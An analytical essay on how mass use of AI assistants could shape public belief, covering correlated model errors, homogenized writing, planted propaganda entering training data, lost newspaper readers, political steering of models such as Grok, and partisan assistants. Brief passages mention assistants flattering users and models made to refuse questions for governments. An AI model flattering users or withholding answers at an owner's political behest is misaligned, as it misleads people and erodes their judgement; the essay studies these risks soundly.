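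Agreement between assistants can also be falsely reassuring. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would visibly disagree, with at least two on each side, in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. A user who sees every adviser agree can't tell whether they are all right or all wrong. Independent advisers are very rarely all wrong, but advisers that share errors can be much more often. Matthews found that four assistants gave the same account of the Minneapolis shooting, but their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among four independent witnesses.

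There is little evidence so far that models' shared errors have spread to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for them in crowd forecasts on the website Metaculus and detected no influence beyond what new information could explain. But it compared forecasts made before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after the start of February 2023, only about two months after ChatGPT's release. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are much better forecasters than most people.

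### Less variety in writing and ideas

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues in Asia Times that assistants will moderate public opinion, partly because they make people's ideas more alike. He cites a 2026 review by Sourati and colleagues, who argue that language models reinforce dominant styles and push alternative ways of reasoning aside. He also cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Smith thinks some of this convergence would be welcome after years of social media.

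In two experiments on simulated social media, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*) found that AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic. But people participated less, and their comments were closer to the summary. That may be worthwhile in a single discussion. If similar summaries appeared in most discussions of a subject, however, an argument the summaries omitted might disappear from all those discussions. More uniform comments do not necessarily mean more uniform beliefs, because people can repeat a summary's points without changing their minds.

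Unusual ideas may suffer most when most people use AI assistants. The political scientist Henry Farrell and a co-author explain in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare cases. Small groups, people who appear little in the training text and anyone facing something new are therefore likely to get worse answers. People who don't use assistants may notice what the models miss, but this becomes less likely as more people rely on them.

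### Planted text, lost readers and political control

When few people used assistants, no one had much reason to write false articles to get them into the models' training text or search results. Once most people use assistants, an article that gets in can reach anyone who asks about the subject. Forethought, a research organization, warns that AI-written propaganda could also become training data for later models and entrench their biases.

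In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, the assistants rebutted false stories about 75% of the time. The test did not show whether anyone had written those stories to influence the models. The rate may change as more people use assistants, because wider use gives propagandists more reason to target the models and companies more reason to defend them.

Pew's 2025 study suggests that AI summaries keep readers from clicking through to articles. The study didn't measure closures, but if readers do click less, the damage to publishers could come suddenly. A hypothetical local newspaper that earns $1 million a year from online readers and costs $800,000 to run would survive losing 10% of that income but close if it lost 30%. People who have never used an assistant would then lose the newspaper too, and assistants would lose a source. Reference sites that rely on some readers becoming volunteers could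 decline in a similar way.

Owners and governments also gain influence when a few models answer most questions. Forethought points out that changing the behavior of many AI systems at once could be much easier than changing the behavior of as many people or organizations. xAI's attempt to change Grok's politics in 2025 ended in embarrassment, and Smith reports that Renault and colleagues found Grok still corrected Republican posts more often than Democratic ones, so steering a model's politics precisely may be hard. But one failure doesn't show that later attempts will fail, and a government can get much of what it wants by having a model refuse to answer.

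In the 3G study, mobile networks increased internet use even in countries that censored the internet, but approval of the government fell only where the internet was uncensored. An assistant could likewise weaken official falsehoods in one country and protect them in another, depending on how much political control each government has over it.

### Rival partisan assistants

Opinions might not converge if people on the left and right chose different assistants. For example, two camps might start with average opinions of −2 and +2 on a scale from −5 to 5. Burn-Murdoch's rule would give the assistant's answer a weight of 20%.

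| Assistants' answers | Gap between the camps (4.0 at the start) |
|---|---|
| Both camps hear 0 | 3.2 |
| The camps hear −2 and +2 | 4.0 |
| The camps hear −4 and +4 | 4.8 |

As the rule implies, the camps move apart only if the assistants are more extreme than their users. In the middle row, the gap between the camps stays the same, but people within each camp move closer together. Each camp would then have its own shared mistakes.

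Hanania expects little demand for partisan assistants, but on X, users who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican and those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic, which suggests that some sorting by party has already happened. Smith quotes figures from Renault and colleagues showing that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The two groups still get some of the same facts, but the bots agree less often than Matthews's single example suggests.

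### Benefits that also need many users

Some benefits also depend on wide use. Two people arguing about a bus fare can settle it more easily if both trust the same source. If only one of them has a reliable assistant, that person may only be able to say that the other is wrong.

Making claims easier to check could also change what politicians say. Suppose a false claim wins over 2% of the voters who don't check it and loses 3% of those who do. The claim gains votes as long as fewer than 40% of voters check it. An early study would find politicians lying as much as ever, even if lying would lose them votes once more people checked. Forethought hopes that tools that let anyone see a speaker's record of accuracy will have a similar effect.

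The first step has some support. Smith cites an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. Professional fact-checks had similar effects. There is less evidence that voters punish a politician whose claim turns out to be false. Loyal supporters may forgive the politician or decide that the assistant is biased.

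### Studying publics instead of individuals

In another paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to individuals who reason well. People usually form their political views in groups, and democracy depends on groups that can bargain with each other and accept defeat. Farrell and Han would study "publics", meaning people who face a common problem, and the feedback through which they come to see themselves as a group and act together.

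Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Islamic centres, churches, childcare providers and rural organizers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the decision. Their leaders had spent years negotiating in regular meetings, and the coalition held together. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

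An experiment that measured each member's opinion on abortion would have shown two sides far apart, but not that the members could work together. If Farrell and Han are right, whether people's beliefs converge matters less than both optimists and pessimists assume. Farrell and Han worry instead about campaigns that use AI to send each voter a tailored message. Such a campaign may win an election, but its supporters have never had to deal with one another and may split at the first disagreement.

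This is a good criticism of the experiments, but Farrell and Han ask questions about AI rather than make predictions. They accept that ISAIAH is not typical and that strong civic groups in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis. People also need some common facts to bargain over. Researchers could test the idea by giving a random half of a union's branches an assistant that summarizes members' views, then checking a year later whether those branches had settled more disputes and kept more members than the others.

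### Whether early choices persist

Forethought argues that the first widely used assistants could influence public reasoning for a long time. People who reason well are better at choosing tools that help them reason, and people with poor tools may not recognize better ones. Models are also trained on text that earlier models wrote, and users learn what to expect from early products. If people come to trust an imperfect assistant, a better one may not easily replace it.

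Other forces work in the opposite direction. Deception makes people suspicious and provokes opposition, and outside facts limit how wrong a community can be. Forethought accepts this but fears that AI will change faster than people and institutions can adapt.

The disagreement is over whether early effects on belief shrink or grow with each new generation of models. Suppose early choices make public beliefs 10 points less accurate than they would otherwise be, and each generation multiplies that gap by $k$. After three generations, the gap shrinks to about 1 point if $k$ is 0.5 but grows to about 17 points if $k$ is 1.2. Nobody has measured $k$, and Forethought's historical examples, such as the Enlightenment and closed cults, show only that good and bad reasoning can each sustain itself in some conditions.

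Social media gives mixed evidence. Platforms replaced their early feeds, but people on X kept following accounts that the ranked feed had introduced them to, which suggests that users' habits can outlast the design that produced them.

### Which forecasts depend on scale

The largest benefits optimists expect, such as a common set of facts, depend on wide use. But wide use also makes each remaining error more harmful and gives more people a reason to influence the assistant. Optimists therefore need to show both that assistants correct individuals and that people can still find and fix the assistants' own mistakes.

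Pessimists can add manipulation and the loss of news sources to the harms they find in individual conversations. But flattery, one of their main fears, may do less damage to collective judgement than to individuals. An assistant that just repeats each user's opinion leaves the majority view unchanged, because it makes different mistakes with different people. A confident assistant that tells everyone the same falsehood would mislead the majority more, even if it never flattered anyone.

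Sceptics estimate the total effect by adding up small changes in individuals, which leaves out newspapers that close and politicians who change their behaviour. Sceptics can fairly reply that such effects are easy to imagine and that critics of social media have often assumed them without measuring them.

### What rollout studies could show

Researchers could measure some of these effects by varying the share of people in a community who have an assistant. They could offer free access and training to 10% of adults in some towns, 50% in others, 90% in a third group and none in comparison towns. They would compare people who received no offer in the 90% towns with people in the comparison towns. Any difference would be an effect on people who received no offer, which ordinary trials cannot detect. All the towns would need the same version of the assistant, or a change in the product could be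 mistaken for an effect of scale.

Such a trial would need many towns, because 10,000 people in one town share the same newspaper and local scandals. It would also have to start where few people use assistants.

New languages offer an easier way to study these effects. Guriev and colleagues cite research that found protests increased in countries where people speak a language Facebook had just added. Researchers could similarly compare regions before and after an assistant becomes good at the local language, and check whether rumours last as long and local newspapers keep their readers.

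Neither approach would capture how national politicians, large newspapers and the models themselves change in response to widespread use. Those changes would be much the same in every town, so they would still cancel out in a comparison between towns. To study them, researchers would have to compare whole countries, and there are far fewer countries than towns.
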